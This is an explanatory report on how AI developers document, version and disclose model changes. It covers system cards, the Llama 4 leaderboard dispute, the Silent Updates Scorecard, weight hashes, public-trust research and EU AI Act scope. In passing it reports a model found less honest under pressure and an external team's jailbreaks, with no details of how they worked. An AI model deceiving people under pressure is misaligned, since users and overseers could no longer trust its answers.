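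OpenAI and Google now document more of their releases. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card as an appendix on 22 September 2026, the day it released them, so a developer can publish safety results for less capable models without writing a separate card. Google's list includes cards for small models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro dated February 2026, when the model was still a preview. It has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google says in a footnote it released only as an experiment.

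Other developers started later. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first xAI model with an extensive card. Laws now require some of this reporting, and Anthropic's card refers to Californian and European rules.

### STREAM and audit cards

Researchers have proposed templates that would make these documents easier to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) provides one for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist while writing a report, and outsiders can use it to judge the finished version.

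The Gemini 3.7 Flash card shows what such a template could add. Google writes that experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model gained a "modest" advantage over people using the web, and that "a subset" of them obtained accurate information for every step of the scenarios. It concludes that the model reached an alert threshold but not the critical one. The card omits the number of experts, their scores and the levels of the thresholds. With those details, another specialist could judge whether the conclusion follows.

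Publishing an exact account of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and Meta withholds part of its description of its safeguards to avoid weakening them. But a developer can publish the number of testers and the scores without publishing the questions. STREAM's first version covers only chemistry and biology, so it would not have settled the differences between the Cybench figures.

The checklist in *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) covers who carried out an audit, what they examined and how, what access they had, and what protected the process from interference. Meta reports, for example, that an external team found a handful of working jailbreaks and that Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before launch. A reader would interpret that result differently depending on whether the team had worked for two days or two months, and whether Meta could veto what the team reported.

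## Whether published test results describe the model people use

A test result is useful to a customer only if the developer tested the same model that the customer gets. Outsiders usually have to take the developer's word for this. In April 2025, Meta advertised the score of one version of a model but released a different version.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where people read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model, known as an Elo score, and publishes a ranking. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of the comparisons between them.

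On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised a score of 1417, which put it second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then found in the fine print that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", which was not available to the public. Meta had "optimized" that version "for conversationality".

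Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Willison's *Llama 4* reproduces a launch post by a Meta vice-president, who also attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". But the post did not indicate that the model people could download was a different one, and Willison, who follows such releases closely, told The Verge that he had missed the small print. He called the score "completely worthless to me" because he could not use the model that had received it.

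Two days after the release, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental`, was customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said it was adding the downloadable version. In the comparisons, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version, once added, ranked 32nd.

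Whether Meta broke the leaderboard's rule depends on which version of Maverick counts as the "model". In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the leaderboard, promised to list only models that other people could use by download, through an API or as a service. The released version of Maverick met that condition, but the variant with the high score did not. LMSYS had not specified which version had to be available, and The Verge concluded that Meta had not explicitly violated the rule.

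The problem went beyond one leaderboard. Kahn reports that Meta later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores on particular benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, as telling the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". LeCun had little to do with building Llama 4, but his account matches the company's admission. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on the test questions.

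A developer can also inflate a score by testing many variants and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some developers did this on LMArena. It attributed at least 18 anonymous entries to Meta because they gave answers such as "I am Llama, and I was trained by Meta." A model can be wrong about its origin, but 18 consistent cases are fairly good evidence that the entries were Meta's.

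If 18 variants are equally good and chance typically moves each measured score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 18 points too high on average. Arena replied in *Our response* that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped the smaller company Cohere test nine. That answers the charge of favouritism but not the objection that selecting the highest score introduces an upward bias. Arena now treats the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. The new votes remove the effect of luck, but a developer can still choose to release the variant that voters like best.

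Arena has also closed the loophole that Meta used. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a public ranking before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. An earlier version from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, had the same rule but also let developers choose a system prompt for the test. A model with the same weights as the released one could therefore have been tested with instructions that ordinary users never got. The newer version omits that permission.

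Anyone could check Maverick because Meta had published its weights. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, Arena relies largely on the written confirmation.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

No leaderboard sets rules for the results that developers publish in their own system cards. Abraham and Bucknall created the Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, to find out how much outsiders can verify. It scores nine developers on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, the retirement of old models, the link between safety tests and versions, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Most questions are worth one point, and the maximum score is 37.

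The nine developers scored 16.4 points on average, or 44.4 per cent of the maximum. The last column of the table shows how many points each developer earned, out of seven, for linking safety tests to model versions.

| Developer | Points | Share of applicable points | Safety-test points (of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 23 of 37 | 62.2% | 4 |
| Cohere | 22 of 35 | 62.9% | 3 |
| Anthropic | 20 of 37 | 54.1% | 5 |
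| Google | 18 of 37 | 48.6% | 4 |
| xAI | 15 of 37 | 40.5% | 4 |
| Mistral | 15 of 37 | 40.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 37 | 40.5% | 0 |
| AI21 | 12 of 35 | 34.3% | 2 |
| Meta | 8 of 37 | 21.6% | 4 |

OpenAI has the most points, but Cohere has the highest percentage only because it was scored on fewer questions. Abraham and Bucknall did not score Cohere or AI21, an Israeli developer, on the two questions that compare a chatbot with an API, because neither company had a comparable chatbot. This reduced the maximum for both companies to 35 points. OpenAI was scored on both questions and earned nothing on either. On the 35 points that applied to both OpenAI and Cohere, OpenAI would have 65.7 per cent and Cohere 62.9.

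The totals are also a poor guide to whether a developer's test results describe the model it serves. Retirement policy accounts for 12 of the 37 points, because three of its questions, each answered with a number of days, are worth up to three points each. The link to safety tests accounts for only seven. Meta came last overall but earned as many of those seven points as OpenAI. Mistral and DeepSeek earned none of them, though their totals were almost twice Meta's.

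The answers to individual questions are more informative.

| What an outsider can find | Developers |
| --- | --- |
| A version or date in the model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Instructions for pinning a snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot that the developer tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to tie a served answer to a test report | 0 of 9 |
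| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |

Most developers publish serious test results and give their models versioned names, but do not connect the two in a way that others can check. The last row is less worrying than the one above it, because a usage policy sets out what customers may do, and a company can reasonably have one policy for all its models.

Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, mostly for launches and prices, but only two use it to report changes that affect safety. It is unclear whether three or four describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, because the paper says "four of nine" but then gives 3/9 in brackets.

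The seven hosting companies had a separate set of four questions, which covered the model version, technical details such as numerical precision, permanent identifiers, and records of past versions. Six scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. These scores hardly distinguish between the hosts. Replicate scored the same as Groq, even though Replicate has the most exact identifiers in the sample.

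### How reliable the Scorecard is

One person did all the scoring. Another author checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, supported each score, but did not score the companies independently. No one knows, therefore, how often two scorers would disagree, and the one-point gap between OpenAI and Cohere means little. The finding that no developer lets outsiders link an answer to a test report is much more reliable. A single counterexample would disprove it, and Abraham and Bucknall looked for one in the developers' documentation, archived pages and the appendices of system cards.

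Under the study's strict criteria, a developer gets no credit for a practice outsiders cannot observe, even if its staff follow it carefully. This suits a study of what the public can verify, but a low score is not evidence of bad conduct. Meta's score is especially uncertain because its API had a waiting list or was only a preview for parts of the study, and the researchers could not inspect some features.

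The paper has a few inconsistencies besides the changelog figure. The text describes Cohere as the highest-scoring developer, but the table ranks it second. The paper also gives `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias, although Anthropic says it is a fixed snapshot, and elsewhere the paper accepts this for that generation of models. These errors have little effect on the main result, but they are a reason to check an individual score before relying on it.

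Finally, the Scorecard relies on documentation, much of it consulted in May 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic released their current models. OpenAI's undated snapshot `gpt-6-astra`, for example, has the same name as the model in its system card, so OpenAI might get credit in a new scoring for naming the model it tested. The scorers would still have to establish whether customers can check that they are getting that model.

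### From the GPT-5 system card to an answer

Abraham and Bucknall call the missing connection a chain of custody, a term from criminal investigations, where it means a record showing that the item tested in a laboratory is the one the police collected. For an AI model, the chain has to run from the tested snapshot to the answer that a customer receives. Their main example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 with a forty-page system card. A customer who wants to know whether the safety results apply to a particular answer has to do four things:

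1. Find out which model OpenAI tested. The system card gives results for `gpt-5-thinking`, which reasons before it answers, and `gpt-5-main`, which is faster.
2. Find the same model in the API. OpenAI uses different names there, including `gpt-5`, an alias for the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and `gpt-5-chat-latest`.
3. Confirm that the snapshot in the API is the one that OpenAI tested.
4. Confirm that this snapshot, with the same filters and instructions as in the test, produced the answer.

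A customer cannot confirm the third step, because OpenAI does not say in the card which dated snapshot produced the results. For the reasoning model, it was probably the snapshot with the launch date in its name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains that GPT-5 in the API is the reasoning model from ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *GPT-5* lists only that one snapshot. But OpenAI could have run some of the tests on a slightly earlier version of the weights, and the names would not show it.

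Researchers could not test a fixed version of `gpt-5-main`, ChatGPT's non-reasoning model, because OpenAI offered it in the API only as `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an alias without a dated snapshot. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot so that researchers could compare results over time. Another user found that the model suited their product best but considered it "really risky" to rely on without a way to pin the version.

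In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a system of reasoning and non-reasoning models with a router that chose between them. Users would need to know which model had answered them before they could find the relevant test results in the system card.

Anthropic comes closer to completing the third step and is the only developer to get partial credit for naming the tested snapshot. It says in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the identifier `claude-opus-4-7` always refers to the same weights. But for some dangerous abilities, it reported the highest score from any of several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means some of the figures do not describe the model customers use.

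The fourth step fails at all nine developers. An API usually returns the model's name with each answer, but even a dated name such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` only shows which model OpenAI says it used. Each developer's own software writes the name into the response without calculating it from the weights, so the software could attach the same name to an answer from any other model.

The model name a company returns is still useful evidence. A company that deliberately returned false names would risk its contracts and reputation, and customers can keep the names as a record. But the name can be wrong by mistake, or it can be correct even though something else has changed. During the faults of August 2025, for example, Anthropic served customers Claude Sonnet 4 with the correct weights, but on servers that did not run them properly.

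Researchers also have limited time left to repeat OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedules older GPT-5 snapshots for removal from its API on 11 December 2026. The forum thread *Clarification needed* quotes a customer notice that lists `gpt-5-2025-08-07` among them. Microsoft's Azure may keep that snapshot until February 2027, according to an automated answer in *Clarification on OAI model expiration date* (2026), but Azure adds its own filter by default. Once both services have removed it, researchers outside the two companies will have no obvious way to rerun the tests and will have to rely on the scores in the system card.

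### What a content hash can prove

A developer could remove the doubt about which model a name refers to by labelling each model with a content hash, as Replicate does. The hash is a string calculated from every byte of a file, so changing a single weight produces a completely different string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives a 256-bit string, usually written as 64 characters. No one knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash identifies one exact file.

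A commercial host can give its models permanent, exact identifiers, as Replicate does. One of Replicate's identifiers, shown in Docs.rs' programming guide *Module replicate_rust::version*, is 64 characters long and begins with `5797a99e`. A tester can record such an identifier with the results.

The practice does not cover every model on the site. Replicate's *Official models* describes a group of more than 100 that customers can request without specifying a version and that the company updates to the latest release. Replicate promises a stable API for these models, so a customer's program will keep working, but the model behind it can still change.

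A hash specifies which version of a model a customer is requesting from Replicate, but it does not prove that Replicate ran that version. To verify a hash, a person has to calculate it from the model file. Someone who has downloaded the weights can do that with their own copy, but a customer who sends a hash to Replicate has to trust the company to load the matching version. Abraham and Bucknall therefore go slightly too far when they argue that a tester who has recorded a hash can later verify that Replicate is serving an identical model.

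Customers of closed models have no file to check. OpenAI could still commit itself to one exact file by publishing the hash of a model's weights in its system card. No one can reconstruct the weights from the hash, so secrecy would be a poor reason not to publish it. A regulator or auditor who later got access to the company's servers could calculate the hash of the weights in use and compare it with the published one. Customers could make a similar comparison only if the developer used special hardware, such as the Nvidia chips that Cai and colleagues tried.

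A hash of the weights would also leave out the system prompt, the filters and the router. A developer could hash those too, but they change more often, so customers would frequently see new hashes. One model might need several hashes for its weights alone. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware, and if each needs the weights in a different format, what Anthropic considers one model will have three hashes.

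A hash also cannot show how much a model has changed, because correcting one byte and replacing the whole model both produce an entirely new string. If the hash of the served model no longer matched the one in the system card, customers would know that the published results might be out of date, but someone would have to rerun the tests to find out.

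## What is known about the effect on public trust

Few ChatGPT users will try to match an answer to a system card, so the difficulty of linking test results to specific models may have little effect on what the public thinks of AI companies. It may even help the companies, because people can keep trusting a test result that no longer applies to the model they use.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is whether a person or institution deserves it. In the interview *What ought we do?*, published by the Holberg Prize, O'Neill says that "trustworthiness is more important than trust" and that "trust is the response." In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill rejects the common views that trust has greatly declined, that people should have more of it, and that society should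 rebuild it. More trust in an unreliable company would harm the people who relied on it, so the aim should be to trust those who deserve it and refuse trust to those who don't.

People who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 because it ranked second on LMArena were relying on a different version's score. When researchers pointed this out, some of those people presumably trusted Meta less, and they were right to. A versioning rule could therefore succeed even if trust in AI companies stayed the same or fell, as long as it helped people tell which claims to believe.

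### How missing rules could lower trust

If a chatbot becomes curt overnight and its developer says nothing, users may lose trust in the company because they suspect carelessness or concealment, or simply because they dislike the new version. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare users who were told about the change with users who experienced the same change without notice. If both groups lost the same amount of trust, the lack of notice would not explain the loss.

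People may also discount claims that nobody can check. A researcher could test this by showing two groups the same safety result and telling only one of them that an outside body had confirmed that customers receive the tested model. Even if that group trusted the result more, the experiment would not prove that uncheckable claims lower trust in ordinary life, where most people do not know whether anyone has checked.

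Someone who assumes that two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the same has no reason to distrust Anthropic until they find out otherwise. Before then, the name may keep their trust higher than it should be. To establish that misleading names reduce trust, a study would have to show that people draw false conclusions from the names and then trust the company less once they learn the facts.

### Surveys on trust and transparency

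American surveys from 2026 find little trust in AI or in the companies behind it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone survey of 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a yearly survey with Bentley University, whose *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives the wording of the survey's question on trust. The table also includes a Pew Research Center survey that The Next Web (2026) reported, a survey by Anthropic, a February YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

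| Survey | Subject of the question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University | Whether businesses are "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI" | 76% no, 12% yes |
| Quinnipiac University | How often people can trust information generated by AI | 76% only some of the time or hardly ever |
| Gallup | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | 27% a lot or some |
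| Pew, in The Next Web | Confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% little or none |
| Anthropic | Trust in AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |
| YouGov | Trust in AI | 58% not much or not at all |
| Rutgers University | Whether companies should disclose when AI makes decisions about customers | 76% yes |

The strong public demand for transparency is a demand to know when AI is being used. A bank could satisfy most people who answered Quinnipiac's or Rutgers' question by telling customers that a chatbot handles their complaints, without saying which model snapshot the chatbot runs on or when that last changed.

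The answers also depend on what people are asked to trust. In Quinnipiac's poll, 25 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. But 64 per cent of the first group also said that those leading AI development did not represent their interests, compared with 29 per cent of the second. Part of this gap arises because 69 per cent of the second group said they did not know enough to judge. Still, people can evidently rely on a company's product while doubting the company, and a single figure for "trust in AI" does not show this.

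Quinnipiac had asked the same questions about transparency and trust in AI's information a year earlier, for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The national figures hardly changed, although OpenAI's flattery update, the withdrawal of GPT-4o and Anthropic's faults in Claude all happened between the two polls. This is weak evidence that such episodes have little effect on the general public, because other events may have offset their effect. More people were also using AI, with the share who used it for research rising from 37 to 51 per cent.

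Gallup found that the share of people who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026, and from 30 to 20 per cent among those aged 18 to 29. Overall trust was still higher in 2026 than in 2023 and 2024. Companies were replacing their models, and changing them without announcing it, throughout that period, so these practices alone cannot explain why trust first rose and then fell.

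### Experiments in which disclosure lowered trust

People who ask for disclosure may lose trust in those who provide it. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) examined what happens when someone reveals that they used AI for a task. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants (Schilke and Reimann, *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, 2025). People who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

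| Who disclosed the use of AI | Whose trust fell | Size of the fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

Disclosing AI use reduced trust even among participants who knew AI well and used it often. The findings, also reported by the University of Arizona, suggest that people who stay silent lose even more trust if someone else exposes their use of AI.

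We cannot infer from these percentages how better changelogs from OpenAI would affect public trust. A student who learns that a professor used AI may feel cheated of the professor's attention. Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows they are using AI, so a notice about a new version does not reveal any hidden use of it.

A notice could still lower trust by drawing attention to a problem. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. A reader might conclude that a competitor's model was safer only because the competitor had published no such result. In O'Neill's terms, Anthropic would have received less trust for acting in a more trustworthy way.

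If being caught hiding a change damages trust more than disclosing it, a company's best choice depends on how likely outsiders are to find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses 10 points on some scale of trust by announcing a change and 20 if it is caught hiding one. It then loses less trust on average by staying silent whenever the chance of being caught is below one half. Outsiders have trouble detecting changes and even more trouble identifying their causes, so a company might reasonably expect not to be caught. A common rule would help because an honest company would no longer be the only one to lose trust by disclosing.

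*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) examined how the level of detail in notices about AI in news articles affects trust, because researchers knew little about this. Disclosures about AI models can range from one line in a changelog to a system card of several hundred pages, and readers may react differently to each.

### When a better model makes the work worse

People who work with an AI every day learn where it tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) studied this with CAJA, a platform on which people play an abstract game with an AI teammate. The game was new to all the players, so differences in skill or experience mattered less. The experiments showed that a team could do worse after an update even when the update made the AI more accurate.

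Suppose an AI sorts 100 medical scans and gets 80 right, with all 20 errors on blurred scans. A doctor who has noticed this checks every blurred scan herself, corrects the errors and accepts the AI's judgement on the rest, so together they get all 100 right. An update then raises the AI's own score to 90, but eight of its ten errors are now on clear scans. The doctor still checks only the blurred scans, so together they now get 92 right.

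In this invented example, the doctor trusts the AI on clear scans as much as before, although it is now less reliable on them. A notice that the new version is "more accurate" would be true but might encourage her to check less. She needs to know that the AI now makes errors on different kinds of scans.

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a way to retrain a model so that the new version tends to stay correct on the cases the old one got right, which makes the update more compatible with what users have learned. On three datasets, this improved compatibility while keeping accuracy high. A developer could therefore make an update less harmful as well as announce it.

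The study dates from before ChatGPT, and it measured how well teams performed, not what people thought of the AI's developer. A language model can also change in far more ways than a program that sorts cases into categories. But the same basic problem applies to language models. GPT-4's score on a medical exam dropped slightly between its two 2023 snapshots, but far more of its answers changed than that drop suggested. A user who had learned which kinds of question it could answer might have had to relearn them.

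### How Reddit users reacted to new releases

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examines how people respond to updates outside the laboratory, using 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. The researchers used a language model to classify posts about AI models as positive, neutral or negative, and checked it against 150 posts that three people had labelled. They then compared equal periods before and after each release. The table shows the change in the share of posts, in percentage points.

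| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

Developers announced all these releases, so users' reactions cannot show how unannounced releases affect trust. The reactions also had different causes. Posts about DeepSeek-R1 rose from 119 to 2,253, and many of the new ones came from people who could not reach the overloaded service. Claude 4 did well partly because Claude Code became generally available at the same time. Complaints about GPT-5 concerned both its performance and the removal of GPT-4o.

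The result for Claude 4.1 may partly reflect a silent change. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, the same day that the first of that summer's three faults in its service began. Some of the negative posts after the release may have been about these faults rather than the new model. Comparing posts from before and after the release date can't separate the two.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

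On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag on X from 6 to 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed an attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, with some doing both. One user told OpenAI's chief executive that the change was a "really great way to lose our trust forever".

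Lai also found that 27.7 per cent of posts mentioning the loss of choice used the language of rights or fair procedure, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. Among the 31 posts that described the loss in the strongest terms, such as "forced", 16 used the language of rights or fair procedure. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest.

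That is plausible, but the two measures are close in meaning. A person who complains about losing a choice is likely to claim a right to choose, and Lai identified both by searching the same posts for lists of phrases. The figures show how protesters connected the two ideas, but not whether they would have accepted the new model more calmly if the old one had remained available.

Many users in the August protest objected to this change because they had no advance warning and no alternative. OpenAI told users about it, and the name "GPT-5" correctly indicated a different model, so a rule that only required accurate version labels would not have helped those who objected.

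OpenAI permanently retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest movement from August 2025 to March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Protest peaked around the retirement despite the notice. By then the movement was larger, and users knew they were unlikely to get the model back. The notice may have spared people some disruption without making them happier about the decision.

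Wu sorted the posts by theme. The largest named theme was how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust it, at 15.3 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify. Of the posts that made a demand, 46 per cent called for accountability, a category that includes disclosing and explaining major changes to models, and 42 per cent asked for continued access to GPT-4o. Only 3.5 per cent asked for long-term preservation or independent use, for example through fixed snapshots or downloadable weights.

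This is the most direct evidence that some users want the kind of information that developers now leave out. But Wu's accountability category also covers demands that OpenAI answer complaints and take responsibility for its decisions, so it overstates the demand for version information alone. GPT-4o mini, a language model, classified the posts. Wu has compared its classification of users' reasons with those of other models and a human reader on a sample of 200 posts, but has not yet done this for themes and demands. The posts also come from people who had joined a campaign, so they cannot show how many of ChatGPT's users lost trust in OpenAI.

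In September 2025, between the two withdrawals, OpenAI began moving some sensitive conversations to a different model even if the user had selected GPT-4o. It announced the plan on 2 September, and the head of ChatGPT confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen mid-conversation. Users who had missed the announcement could have blamed GPT-4o for another model's answers. Wu found that 21 per cent of posts containing a demand opposed changes to the model's behaviour, including this routing. This is consistent with the idea that unexplained changes and misleading names provoke anger, but Wu did not measure trust before and after users learned of the switch.

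Users may also have been wrong about what had changed. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. People can notice a real difference in tone but describe it inaccurately, or judge a new model's answers to be worse because they expected them to be. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected comments in Japanese and English, also includes complaints about uneven performance and contradictory reasoning. Researchers can check such complaints against a fixed copy of the old model, but not against a general statement that the new model is better.

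OpenAI's conduct may also have added to the anger. According to Wu, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5, and a member of its technical staff later wrote that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon. Even perfect documentation would not have prevented this offence.

### People whose work depends on a fixed model

Losing a model is a practical problem for some people, whatever they think of its developer. One creative professional in Lai's sample called losing GPT-4o without warning "a huge blow to business". Such users spend time learning how a model responds and writing prompts that suit it. Wu points out that large organizations can protect themselves with contracts and technical resources, which individuals and small companies usually lack.

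Researchers also depend on fixed models so that others can repeat their work. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 guideline for reporting medical studies that use language models, recommends that authors report the model's name and version, and the prompts and settings they used. Readers can then tell which model a result applies to, as long as the developer has provided a version to cite.

In March 2025, OpenAI said that the updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT was available in the API as `chatgpt-4o-latest`, and that it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. Wu reports that OpenAI never released a matching dated snapshot. The latest fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. OpenAI removed `chatgpt-4o-latest` on 17 February 2026.

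A doctor who tested ChatGPT's advice with GPT-4o in the summer of 2025 could follow the guideline, report the name, the date and every prompt, and still be unable to identify the exact version of the model. If other researchers used the November 2024 snapshot and got different results, they would not know whether the original study was wrong or the model had changed in between.

Even a study that used a dated snapshot cannot be repeated exactly once that snapshot is retired. Another team can then only re-examine the answers the first team saved or repeat the study with a newer model. Using a newer model can show whether the result holds more widely, but a different outcome would not refute the original.

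Some research on trust also relies on models that companies can retire. Once OpenAI retires GPT-4o mini, nobody outside the company will be able to rerun Wu's classification exactly. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used only open-source language models, chiefly to keep Reddit users' data away from AI companies. This also lets other teams repeat their classification as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights.

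Better version records matter to science even if the public never notices them. A published result about a retired model may have been correct, but a doctor or regulator would be wrong to rely on it as evidence about the model's successor.

### Why polls cannot isolate the effect

None of these surveys, experiments or analyses isolates poor versioning or disclosure as a cause of public distrust. Rahimzadeh and colleagues come closest by comparing opinion before and after many releases. But a release can change a model's abilities, price and availability at once, and their study describes correlations in what Reddit users wrote.

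General polls cannot show how the lack of common versioning and disclosure rules affects public trust, partly because they cover much broader subjects. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked about the leaders of major AI companies. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults which AI tools or models they had heard of and listed mostly product names, such as ChatGPT (recognized by 90 per cent) and Claude (51 per cent). Someone who distrusts "ChatGPT" may never have heard of a model snapshot. They may instead be worried about their job. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States.

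Differences in trust between countries are also hard to attribute to how companies name and document models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and trust their governments most to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. The best-known models have the same names and system cards in all these regions, so something else must account for most of the difference. Poor disclosure could, however, lower trust everywhere by a similar amount.

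That possibility is difficult to test because there is no group of companies with a common rule to compare others against. Comparing individual companies does not help much. OpenAI earned more points for disclosure than Anthropic in Abraham and Bucknall's Scorecard, but the share of negative Reddit posts about OpenAI rose from 27 to 46 per cent between late 2022 and late 2025, while the share for Anthropic fell from 49 to 27 per cent between late 2023 and late 2025. These figures show no sign that the company with better disclosure enjoys more goodwill. However, the posts were written before 2026, the year whose practices the Scorecard describes, and Reddit users may simply have preferred Anthropic's products.

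A developer could run a much better test. OpenAI, which already tries new versions on small groups of users, could give the same update to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one about it, and later ask both how much they trusted the answers and the company. Two more groups could keep the old model, and only one would be told about a trivial but real change. Comparing these two would show how much people react to any notice at all.

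The experiment should also measure whether users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the notice led people to trust the model less but catch more of its mistakes, it would look like a failure in a survey of trust, although it had done what O'Neill thinks matters. The experiment would still measure only the effect of a single notice. A common rule might also make companies more careful about which changes they release, which would benefit users whether or not they read the notices.

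## When a changed model counts as new in European Union law

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to document each general-purpose AI model they put on the EU market and to keep the documents current. Their obligations therefore depend on when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the official answer. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces this part of the Act and bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

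The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic steps of arithmetic, and the model can produce language or turn text into images or video. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

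### One pre-training run, one model

The Commission treats a large pre-training run as the start of a model, and anything the same company later does to that model, before or after release, as part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers compress, merge and retrain their models in so many interlocking steps that a narrower line would be hard to draw. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final text with the consultation draft, notes that a provider's own later training never creates a new model, even if it uses more computing power than the pre-training did.

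Several products with different names or numbers can therefore be one model in law. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model because they differ only in their safeguards. Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and if it did so without a new pre-training run, those two are also one legal model, however much their test results differ. One name can also refer to two legal models in succession. DeepSeek temporarily routed the name `deepseek-v4-flash` to V4.1 Flash, which had a new architecture and so presumably its own pre-training run.

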